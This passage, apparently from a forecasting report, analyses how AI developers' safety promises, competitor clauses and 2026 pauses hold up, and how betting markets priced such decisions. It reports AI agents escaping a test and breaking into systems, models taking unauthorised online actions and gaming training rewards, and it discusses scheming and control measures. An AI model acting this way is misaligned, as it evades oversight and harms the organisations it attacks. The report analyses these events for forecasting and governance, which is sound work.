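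OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. It applies if another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards, and it sets four conditions:

- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
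- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

Anthropic's May 2025 clause was looser. Anthropic could lower its own safeguards as soon as a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, on the grounds that Anthropic's addition to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act, but it did not commit to staying more protective than the rival.

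Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that following its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the option of using lower security for a model when less secure public models are at least as capable.

The reasoning holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt these conditions. Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people exposed, whatever a rival has done. And if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%.

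A company also has to know what safeguards its rival has, and many of them can't be seen from outside. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If so, OpenAI would struggle to meet the first condition of its own clause.

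Two companies can take turns lowering their safeguards even if both obey a rule as strict as OpenAI's. Suppose companies A and B each block 95 of every 100 attempts to misuse their models. Each is willing to cut its safeguards as long as it believes it still blocks at least two more attempts per 100 than the other, but each underestimates the other's number by five.

| Move | What the company believes about its rival | Its new level |
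|---|---|---|
| A cuts | B blocks 90 | 92 |
| B cuts | A blocks 87 | 89 |
| A cuts | B blocks 84 | 86 |
| B cuts | A blocks 81 | 83 |
| A cuts | B blocks 78 | 80 |
| B cuts | A blocks 75 | 77 |

No single cut is larger than six points, and each company still believes it is the safer one. But with 100 attempts against each model, the number that succeed has risen from 10 to 43. If both companies had judged each other's safety correctly, neither could have made any cuts, because each would have had to stay above 95. The decline begins whenever the underestimate is larger than the safety margin, so any underestimate is enough under a clause with no margin, like Anthropic's in 2025.

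Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly, if one careless company sets the standard for all, or gradually, as increases in risk that each look acceptable add up. They also suggest that legal liability might slow this, because a company that recognised a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

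These clauses matter to forecasters mainly because they link decisions that might otherwise look independent. If one company releases a weakly protected model, others should become more likely to relax their safeguards, but only slightly, because OpenAI wrote that it "could" do so and Anthropic that it "might". OpenAI also promised to announce any such change, so outsiders would be able to see when it happens.

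### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy shows how an exception can expand until it replaces the rule. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic replaced this with a broader clause in October 2024 and kept it in May 2025, but still promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

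In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge and rebuilt the policy around safety roadmaps and published risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for the change is that a careful company that stops alone gives the lead to less careful ones. Fudenberg and Koh's model lends this some support because, at least at moderate levels of danger, a leader gains nothing by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. The case against the change is that the pledge now lapses when it would matter most. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams with full knowledge of each other take the least care when they are nearly tied, and a pledge that applies only to a company with a significant lead doesn't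 bind anyone in a race that close.

Under the old text, a forecaster mainly had to estimate whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether Anthropic had safeguards ready. Under the new condition, the forecaster must also estimate how large Anthropic thinks its lead is. That lead is usually short, as AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggested, so pauses should be rare judging by the text alone. Yet InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the early training of new models by six weeks in November, and that Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A company's withdrawal of a promise to pause is therefore weak evidence that it will never pause.

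A forecaster reading the May 2025 text should have allowed for the chance that it would be revised. Anthropic revised the policy at least three times in the 29 months to February 2026. If revisions come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next six months is about 46%. Most revisions leave most promises unchanged, but if half of all revisions weakened a particular promise, the chance of it being weaker six months later would be about 27%.

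### Grading promises against conduct

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest recent attempt to compare what AI companies promise with what they do. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. A score of 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
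| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. They also concluded that reassuring public statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

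One of the 37 indicators concerns the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing safety frameworks. Two years later, the institute found that Z.ai, a Chinese company that had signed as Zhipu AI, still had no published framework. The institute was also still asking Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full one. The promise was easy to keep and easy to check, so these failures are some evidence of how seriously the two companies took it.

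The grades are limited evidence for forecasting. They rest largely on public documents and on a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, so a company that discloses more can earn a better grade for the same conduct. Each reviewer decided how to weight the criteria, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. If two of the seven reviewers had marked OpenAI a full grade lower overall, it would have fallen below Google DeepMind. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long campaigned for strong action against AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers add their own safety controls.

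More fundamentally, the grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, but a forecaster needs to know how reliably the company keeps its promises. xAI may be predictable because it promises so little. OpenAI, which the reviewers counted among the companies retreating from pause pledges, made its first safety pause about two months after the reviewers stopped collecting evidence. A more useful study would list every promise whose trigger has been met and count how many the companies kept. It would have few cases, and in many of them the companies themselves would have decided whether the trigger had been met.

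### A forecast that the strongest promises will fail

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made one of the few explicit forecasts about whether companies will follow the spirit of these policies. His forecast concerns high-assurance safety cases, which are auditable arguments that an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggested a total risk of 0.25% over a company's lifetime as an example of a suitable limit.

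In early 2025 Greenblatt estimated that if a company built, within four years, AI that outperforms top human experts, it would have less than a 20% chance of producing a high-assurance safety case. To produce one, the company would have to protect the model against the best-resourced hacking operations of the most capable states. He thought no company would manage this in time without severely reducing its own productivity.

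It would also have to rule out scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence would be favourable enough to lower his probability of scheming to about 3%, which is still 12 times the limit. Measures to contain a scheming AI might cut the risk tenfold, from 3% to 0.3%, still slightly above the limit, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that this would prove impossible or too burdensome. Help from earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of safety research, but most of it would come from systems that would themselves need safety cases.

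Greenblatt also thought that a company unable to make the safety case would not hold back alone, because a pause long enough to succeed would take many years and end its time at the frontier. He expected companies to carry on even if they believed they were creating a 5% *annual* risk of existential catastrophe, though some might stop if they put the risk above 50%. A company that meant to bind itself could explain its rule publicly and ask employees to hold the company to it, but none had done so. He thought that a notably more responsible company often *shouldn't* pause, because it could use its AI to reduce the risk from others, so he did not regard all of this as bad faith.

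Nobody can score the forecast yet, because its condition has not been met, but the events of 2026 fit it so far. OpenAI treats safety cases as something to work towards and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Greenblatt expected companies to spend a small amount of time on safety delays, so pauses of two and six weeks are consistent with that view, though they would be evidence against a prediction of no pauses at all.

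### Precise, vague and costly promises

A precise promise that a company can keep without much sacrifice deserves a lot of weight. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections that its policy required above a certain threshold, although it had not yet established that the model had crossed that threshold. The protections took work, but with them in place the launch could go ahead. A probability of around 0.9 that a company will keep a promise of this kind seems reasonable, though few cases support the figure.

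Even wording that looks precise can be disputed. When GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach the High level for hacking, safety experts claimed that the company had not applied the safeguards against misaligned models that its framework required. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that those safeguards were necessary only "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. That phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition. A forecaster should assume that the company will choose whichever defensible reading requires less of it.

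Vague promises should barely move a forecast from the base rate. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the 2025 text sets no level of assurance that safeguards must reach, so almost any safeguards could satisfy it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of them specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge. They also made a pause conditional on other companies and countries stopping at the same time, so a company would not break its promise by continuing while others did.

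Companies tend to keep only part of a promise that is hard to keep. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four respected organisations, but gave them only some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, which it had signed after Altman's pledge.

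The forecaster should therefore assign probabilities to several ways a developer might respond to a burdensome promise, as in the table for the invented developer. If that developer declares that its model has crossed a threshold requiring a halt, the forecaster might give 0.2 to a complete stop, 0.5 to a partial or short one, 0.2 to a revised or reinterpreted policy and 0.1 to open defiance. These numbers are low-confidence judgements based on a handful of cases. The probability of a complete stop should be lower still if rivals are close behind. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for standards that would bind every developer.

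## How developers have reacted to one another

A competitor clause assumes that a developer watches its rivals and responds to what they do. Developers were doing this before they wrote such clauses, and in two well-known cases they acted on what they *expected* a rival to do. We can now check whether those expectations were right.

### Two launches hurried by a rival

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Hao and Warzel (2023) report in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that, earlier that autumn, rumours had spread inside the company that Anthropic was building a chatbot. In November, OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one within weeks, according to three people who worked there. The staff added a chat window to the existing GPT-3.5 model while the more advanced GPT-4 was still in preparation.

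Anthropic did have a chatbot, as rumoured, but OpenAI was probably wrong to think it was about to be released. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of the chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, and explained that the gap between Claude and what the public already had was now smaller. By narrowing that gap, ChatGPT may have hastened the release that OpenAI had wanted to beat.

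In May 2024 OpenAI had much better information, because Google had published the date of its annual developer conference, 14 May. *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (The Wall Street Journal, 2024) reports that OpenAI's executives wanted to present a new model, GPT-4o, before the conference. OpenAI launched it on 13 May. Google demonstrated a competing assistant that could talk about what a phone's camera showed, but would not release it until later that year.

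*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, The Washington Post, 2024) reports that OpenAI's safety staff had to fit their tests into about a week, and that the company planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for employees. The Journal adds that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed.

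Both accounts depend heavily on unnamed employees. A forecaster also can't use them to estimate how often a rumour about a rival speeds up a launch, because journalists seldom hear about the rumours that a company ignored.

### Pauses, delays and restrictions from June to September 2026

In the summer of 2026 developers began to slow at least parts of their work. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic reported its three break-ins on 30 July. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests.

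The table lists the confirmed decisions by frontier developers to slow down or limit access between 1 June and 30 September. Each event is one company's decision to pause, delay or restrict one activity or model for a safety reason the company stated. Extending or ending a pause does not count as a new event. The last column shows whether a competitor's comparable decision was already public when the developer acted.

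| Company | Decision | Date taken | Date made public | Disclosure lag | Stated reason | Competitor first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave only selected partners Mythos 5, which lacks hacking safeguards; the public got Fable 5, which has them | June | June | None | Misuse for hacking | No, though Anthropic had done the same in April |
| OpenAI | Paused research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | About 20 July | 18 August | About four weeks | Hugging Face incident | No |
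| OpenAI | Paused some training of models meant for release for two weeks | 20 July to 4 August | In part by 29 July, in full on 18 August | Up to 9 days, or 14 to 29 | The incident and Astra's abilities | No |
| Anthropic | Paused hacking tests of unreleased models | 23 July or later | 31 August | Up to 39 days | Its own incidents | Probably, in part |
| Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | 23 July to about 10 August | 31 August | About 21 to 39 days | Its own incidents | Probably, in part |
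| OpenAI | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules, and slowed the release | 6 or 7 August | 7 August | One day at most | Possible Critical hacking ability | No |
| OpenAI | Held its largest planned training run until 28 August | Not given | 18 August | Unknown | More evidence of safe behaviour needed | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers | By 1 September | 1 September | Unknown | Critical hacking ability | Yes, Anthropic |
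| Meta | Delayed its Muse model by several months | Not given | 15 September | Unknown | Safety and security testing | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Stopped training its most advanced models | Late September | Late September | Days | Unauthorised actions by its agents | Yes, Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Late September | Unknown | Model below its safety standard | Yes, Anthropic and Meta |

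The training in these rows is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating, both companies looked for a cause of the break-ins in this training.

Several candidates fail the definition. The US government, not Anthropic, ordered the suspension of Fable 5 in June. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company has no plans to release it. That doesn't show that Anthropic withheld Model 2 over safety, because developers also build models purely for research or find them too expensive to run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon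 models* says the company paused employees' access to a model that worked unattended for long periods, after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI later restored limited access. The pause was clearly about safety, but its date is too uncertain for the table.

Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI is known to have paused or delayed anything for a stated safety reason in these four months. The table also leaves out limited launches that a company presented as ordinary product decisions.

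OpenAI put Astra on sale 16 days after announcing a two-week pause in training. Altman said at the time that the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A forecaster who lowered the probability of a September launch because of the pause would have made the forecast less accurate.

### How long the public waited to hear

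OpenAI's assessment of Astra had the shortest lag between conclusion and publication. The company reached its conclusion the night before publishing it on 7 August, and announced the resulting pause in the same post. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had also voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

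The two-week training pause is harder to date. OpenAI did not answer when Reuters asked when it had begun, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, so the dates in the table are limits inferred from other facts. OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident, so a pause in response can't have started earlier. The pause seems to have ended by 18 August, so it would have started by 4 August. That gives a lag of 14 to 29 days.

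The lag could be much shorter if a remark by the chief executive counts as disclosure. By 29 July, Altman had said that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, as Axios reported. He did not say how long the pause lasted or which models it affected, so readers knew that some pause had happened but could not have resolved a forecast question about it. The lag was therefore zero to nine days for a vague disclosure and two to four weeks for a usable one.

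Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gives no start dates either. The company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, so a pause in response to its findings would have begun on or after that date. The training pause lasted "several weeks" and was mostly over when the post was published. If "several" means at least three, the pause began by about 10 August.

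On 14 August Anthropic said that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Four days later OpenAI announced its pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging. Yet Anthropic had probably already paused its higher-risk training environments by the time of its 14 August statement. The pause and the statement are compatible, since pausing some environments is narrower than pausing work on a model. But anyone who used the news of 19 August to settle the question "Has Anthropic paused any training this month?" would probably have got it wrong.

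Some lags were much longer. In the same post Anthropic said that in February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards, and that in April it had frozen all changes to its main training environments for roughly a month. During the freeze it found faults in more than 10% of the environments. Around the same time it moved some 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. If the freeze first became public on 31 August, the lag was four to five months.

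Forecasters therefore have to specify whether a question concerns the decision or the announcement. "Will Anthropic pause any training in August?" and "Will Anthropic announce in August that it has paused training?" can have different answers, and forecasters can resolve only the second promptly. They should keep the first open for at least a month after the deadline, though a month would have been too short to detect the April freeze.

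### Counting the events

OpenAI made seven of the eleven decisions, but three of those became public in a single post. The July incident led to three of the seven, and Astra's hacking ability led to two others. The table therefore counts announcements and separate causes as well as decisions.

| Company | Decisions | Announcements | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 | 2 |
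| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts don't rank the companies by caution. OpenAI had the most serious known incident, so it had the most to repair. It also described its measures one by one, whereas a company that announced the same measures as "a temporary slowdown" would have scored one. Meta's single event may fall outside the period, because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, did not say when the company made the decision.

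The base rate depends a good deal on whether we count decisions or their causes. OpenAI and Anthropic made nine such decisions in the 73 days from 20 July to 30 September. If decisions came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any two weeks would be about 82%. But they came in bunches, so it is better to count causes. There were five causes in the same 73 days, which gives a 62% chance. Over the whole four months there were six (leaving out Meta's undated delay), which gives 50%.

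The lowest of these figures is probably the safest starting point for a forecast made at the end of September, because a count that starts on 20 July, the day the trouble began, is bound to give a high rate. But a forecaster who thinks the incidents changed how developers behave has a reason to prefer the recent months, and four months of data is too little to settle this.

### From the July letter to the September pledges

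The companies also reacted to one another in words. The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared as an open letter on 28 July. It warned that AI systems able to automate AI research might improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow development deliberately. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately, which made it easier to sign.

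The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior people from Meta and Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count of first-day signatures: 546 from Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%), and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%). The percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

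OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Zuckerberg published a very different manifesto the same day, arguing that wide access to powerful AI would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly misaligned, could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and running them as a network. He wrote that every frontier developer should behave as if the incident had happened to it.

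Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since the other steps depend on other companies and governments. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Altman soon agreed that frontier development needed pacing and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Zuckerberg disagreed on 15 September. Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* reports that he thought an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because a company could simply delay a model it considered unsafe. He argued that users would abandon AI systems that didn't do what they intended, and that companies would pay for any harm they caused. He gave Meta's delay of Muse as an example.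 TMTPost's *Meta扎克伯格：当安全需要时，AI实验室可自行放缓研发* quotes him as adding that Meta had just done it, without asking others to go first.

Amodei and Altman were closer to each other than to Zuckerberg in their statements, but a forecaster who compared their companies' actions would see a different pattern. Altman's pledge matched a statement that was itself only a promise so far. Placing an evaluator inside OpenAI with access to its training runs would have been an action. Zuckerberg rejected the call to slow down together, but he reported a delay of several months, which, if he described it accurately, set Meta back more than any pledge had yet set back OpenAI. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he also said that independent experts were already reviewing Meta's work, but this is much less access than Amodei had proposed.

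Matching a rival's public position and matching its actions need separate forecasts because they happen at very different speeds. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter within hours, and Altman backed the evaluator plan within days. Developers took weeks or months to match each other's actions, when they did so at all. Suppose that on 13 September a forecaster had given a probability of 0.8 to "OpenAI will match Anthropic on embedded evaluators by 30 September". The squared error would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the question meant a public pledge, but (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it meant evaluators at work, with none in place by the deadline.

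### A rival, an incident or outside pressure

Anthropic disclosed its training pause 13 days after OpenAI did, and *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as the second company to do so. Anthropic may have been reacting to OpenAI, but both companies had also just discovered break-ins by their own models and were under pressure from employees, Congress and the press.

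The strongest evidence that Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI comes from the start of the episode. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted its own investigation in July. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office says that this review began two days after the disclosure and that the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have paused in August, because it would not have known it had anything to repair.

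This is a reaction to information, however, not to competition. Anthropic learned from OpenAI that such break-ins could happen, looked for them and found some. Any company that learns of an incident can do the same, whether or not it cares about keeping up with OpenAI. A developer's disclosure of an incident should therefore raise a forecaster's probability that other developers will soon report similar ones, as Anthropic did nine days later, and that they will then pause the work involved.

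There is less evidence that Anthropic copied OpenAI's *pause*. Anthropic's pause began by about 10 August, so OpenAI's announcement on 18 August can't have caused it. Altman's remark in July or OpenAI's Astra announcement on 7 August could have influenced it, but Anthropic mentions neither as a reason.

The companies' choices of what to pause fit the incident explanation better. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code and using internet-connected tools in its research systems, the access that had made the July break-in possible. Anthropic paused hacking tests, where its own incidents had occurred, and then the training environments most likely to produce the same behaviour. Each company resumed as it finished repairs. A company pausing for show, or to keep up with a rival, would have had little reason to be so selective.

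OpenAI's statements about its motives are inconsistent. Its head of research, Mia Glaese, told reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. On the same day, OpenAI stressed that the measures were part of a broader tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach, Axios reported. The company later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Both accounts are probably partly right, since OpenAI assessed Astra's hacking ability while still repairing the systems that had failed in July.

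An incident alone may not lead a developer to pause, though. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but no pause at Google is publicly known. Google may have fixed the fault without pausing, or paused without announcing it, as Anthropic did in April.

Outside pressure came from several directions. Nolan reports that commentators, including a well-known pseudonymous one widely thought to work at OpenAI, treated the August pauses as a success of the July letter. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Members of Congress were calling for new measures, including an AI Kill Switch Act promoted by Rep. Lieu's office. Both companies were also preparing to go public, which made a further scandal expensive.

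OpenAI's first pause came about a week before the letter, so the letter probably didn't cause it. Pressure from employees could still have led to the pause, since they may have been saying the same things inside the company for weeks. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the letter, so the same worried people may have written it and pressed for the pause. A larger share of Anthropic's employees signed, so if signatures are a fair measure of internal pressure, Anthropic should have been quicker to pause than OpenAI. It probably wasn't, but its employees may also have trusted their company more than OpenAI's employees trusted theirs.

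### Why the order of events settles so little

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three explanations for Anthropic's pause a one-third chance and then learns that OpenAI paused first. That order was certain if Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI's pause, but it was also likely under the other two explanations, because OpenAI discovered its incident first and, having had the worst breach, was under the most pressure. If each of those two explanations makes the order 80% likely, the probability that Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI rises only from 0.33 to 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.8), or 0.38.

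OpenAI made its announcement first, then Anthropic, then Meta, but nobody outside the companies knows the order in which they acted. If Meta delayed Muse in the spring, it slowed down before the other two, although a table sorted by announcement date lists it third from last. Anthropic's April freeze came before every pause in the table, but OpenAI can't have been responding to the freeze unless it had heard about it privately.

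A company can react to a rival's move before it happens. OpenAI hurried the release of ChatGPT because it expected a rival's launch. Similarly, a developer that expects its rival to announce a pause might announce its own a day earlier, so that it looks like the leader and the rival looks like the follower.

Cases with only one of the three causes would be more informative. The closest is OpenAI, which paused in the days after 20 July following a serious incident of its own, when no rival had publicly paused and the letter had not yet appeared. This supports the incident explanation, but it is a single case, and the incident was unusually severe.

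OpenAI's restriction on Astra is the best candidate for imitation. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos-class models in April and June, so by September OpenAI had a working example to follow. But OpenAI's own policy required safeguards for models with Astra's level of hacking ability, and the company had commercial reasons to work closely with security customers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees the sale of defensive hacking tools as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic's example may have shown that customers would accept limited access without being the reason OpenAI restricted Astra.

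Rivalry may better explain why developers announced pauses than why they paused. Anthropic did not have to disclose its training pause on 31 August, and until then it had not disclosed the larger April freeze. By the end of August its main competitor was getting credit for caution, and Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look the most attuned to safety without slowing enough to lose customers. If that is right, a developer's announcement raises the probability that a rival will soon announce a pause more than the probability that the rival will begin one.

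## Public forecasts and betting markets on developers' decisions

In June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's first safety pause, people could bet on such a pause on Kalshi, an American exchange where traders buy and sell contracts on future events. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a copy of the contract, gave a 13% chance that xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause research for safety reasons before 2027.

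Outsiders can get probabilities for developers' decisions from betting markets and from forecasting platforms, where people post forecasts without staking money. Few of these forecasts concern safety decisions, and even fewer have a clear outcome to score them against.

### From opinions to a probability

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people enter a probability for a question and can change it until the question closes, and the site combines their answers. By January 2025, 81 people had answered *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing*, which concerned a pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026. The median answer, which Metaculus displayed, was 4.0%. A few much higher answers raised the mean to 6.7%.

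*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes how trading sets prices on Polymarket, a betting market where one digital dollar buys a pair of shares, one Yes and one No, and the winning share later pays a dollar. If one trader offers $0.30 for Yes and another offers $0.70 for No, the exchange creates the pair from their combined dollar, and the price of Yes is $0.30. Someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance expects to gain $0.20 on each Yes share at that price, so they will keep buying until the price gets close to $0.50 or they run out of money. The people who stake the most therefore have the most influence on the price, whereas a median counts everyone about equally.

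Prices of unlikely events can stay too high because traders earn little by correcting them. When Yes costs $0.03, a trader certain that the event won't happen can buy No for $0.97, but earns only $0.03 and may wait months for it. In May 2025, Manifold's market on the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* was at 12%, and a month later Metaculus itself was at 2.5%. A trader who believed 2.5% could have expected a profit of about 11% by buying No on Manifold, so slow payment alone doesn't explain the gap. But Manifold uses play money, and the profit was probably not worth the trouble.

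### What the wording has to settle

The Metaculus rules required an announcement that a company was pausing *all* training runs above a certain size for safety reasons, for any length of time. Kalshi's contract covers a pause of "any AI research training or development" and resolves based on reporting by The New York Times. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. This seems to satisfy Kalshi's wording, if the Times reported it, but it would not have satisfied the Metaculus wording because OpenAI was pausing only some of its work, as Axios noted at the time. If Kalshi's contract resolves as Yes, the June price of 13% will have a squared error of 0.76.

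Kalshi's traders also had to forecast what the Times would report. If a company kept a pause quiet, as Anthropic did with its April freeze, the pause could not settle the contract until the Times reported it.

A question about a company's own risk levels has another weakness, because the company can change the levels. In late 2024 AI Digest, which runs a yearly forecasting survey, asked whether OpenAI would report a High level of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk by the end of 2025, and asked a similar question about persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the CBRN category with a narrower one for biological and chemical weapons and dropped the persuasion category. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports that AI Digest expected to resolve both questions as ambiguous.

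Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the persuasion question was voided but the CBRN question was eventually resolved as Yes. Metaculus' version of the CBRN question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, was still unresolved in July 2026, six months after its scheduled resolution, and stood at 10%. The same forecast could therefore be right, wrong or impossible to score, depending on the judge. The question should have stated how it would be resolved if OpenAI renamed or dropped the category.

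What people are forecasting can also depend on who resolves the question. One Manifold question asked which of OpenAI's High thresholds an AI system would reach first, and its writer promised to resolve it once they were personally more than 90% sure, even if the system was unreleased. Forecasters were therefore predicting a capability and the writer's opinion of it. If the question had instead been resolved by OpenAI's own report, they would have been predicting OpenAI's decision.

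For the invented developer with a launch due by 31 March, a usable question would be: "Will the company state on its website by the end of 31 March that it has delayed this model and give safety as a reason?" Under the rules, a missed launch without a statement should count as No, and a delay to a smaller version shouldn't count.

### How the forecasts turned out

The table lists forecasts of safety-relevant decisions with deadlines at the end of 2025. The squared errors are for each group's combined forecast.

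| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three developers announces a pause on all large training runs | 85, Metaculus, June 2025 | 2.5% | No such announcement known | 0.001 |
| Three or more developers jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities | 58, Metaculus, June 2025 | 10% | No such statement known | 0.01 |
| OpenAI reports Medium risk for hacking | Up to 421, AI Digest | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
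| OpenAI reports Medium risk for autonomy | Up to 421, AI Digest | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
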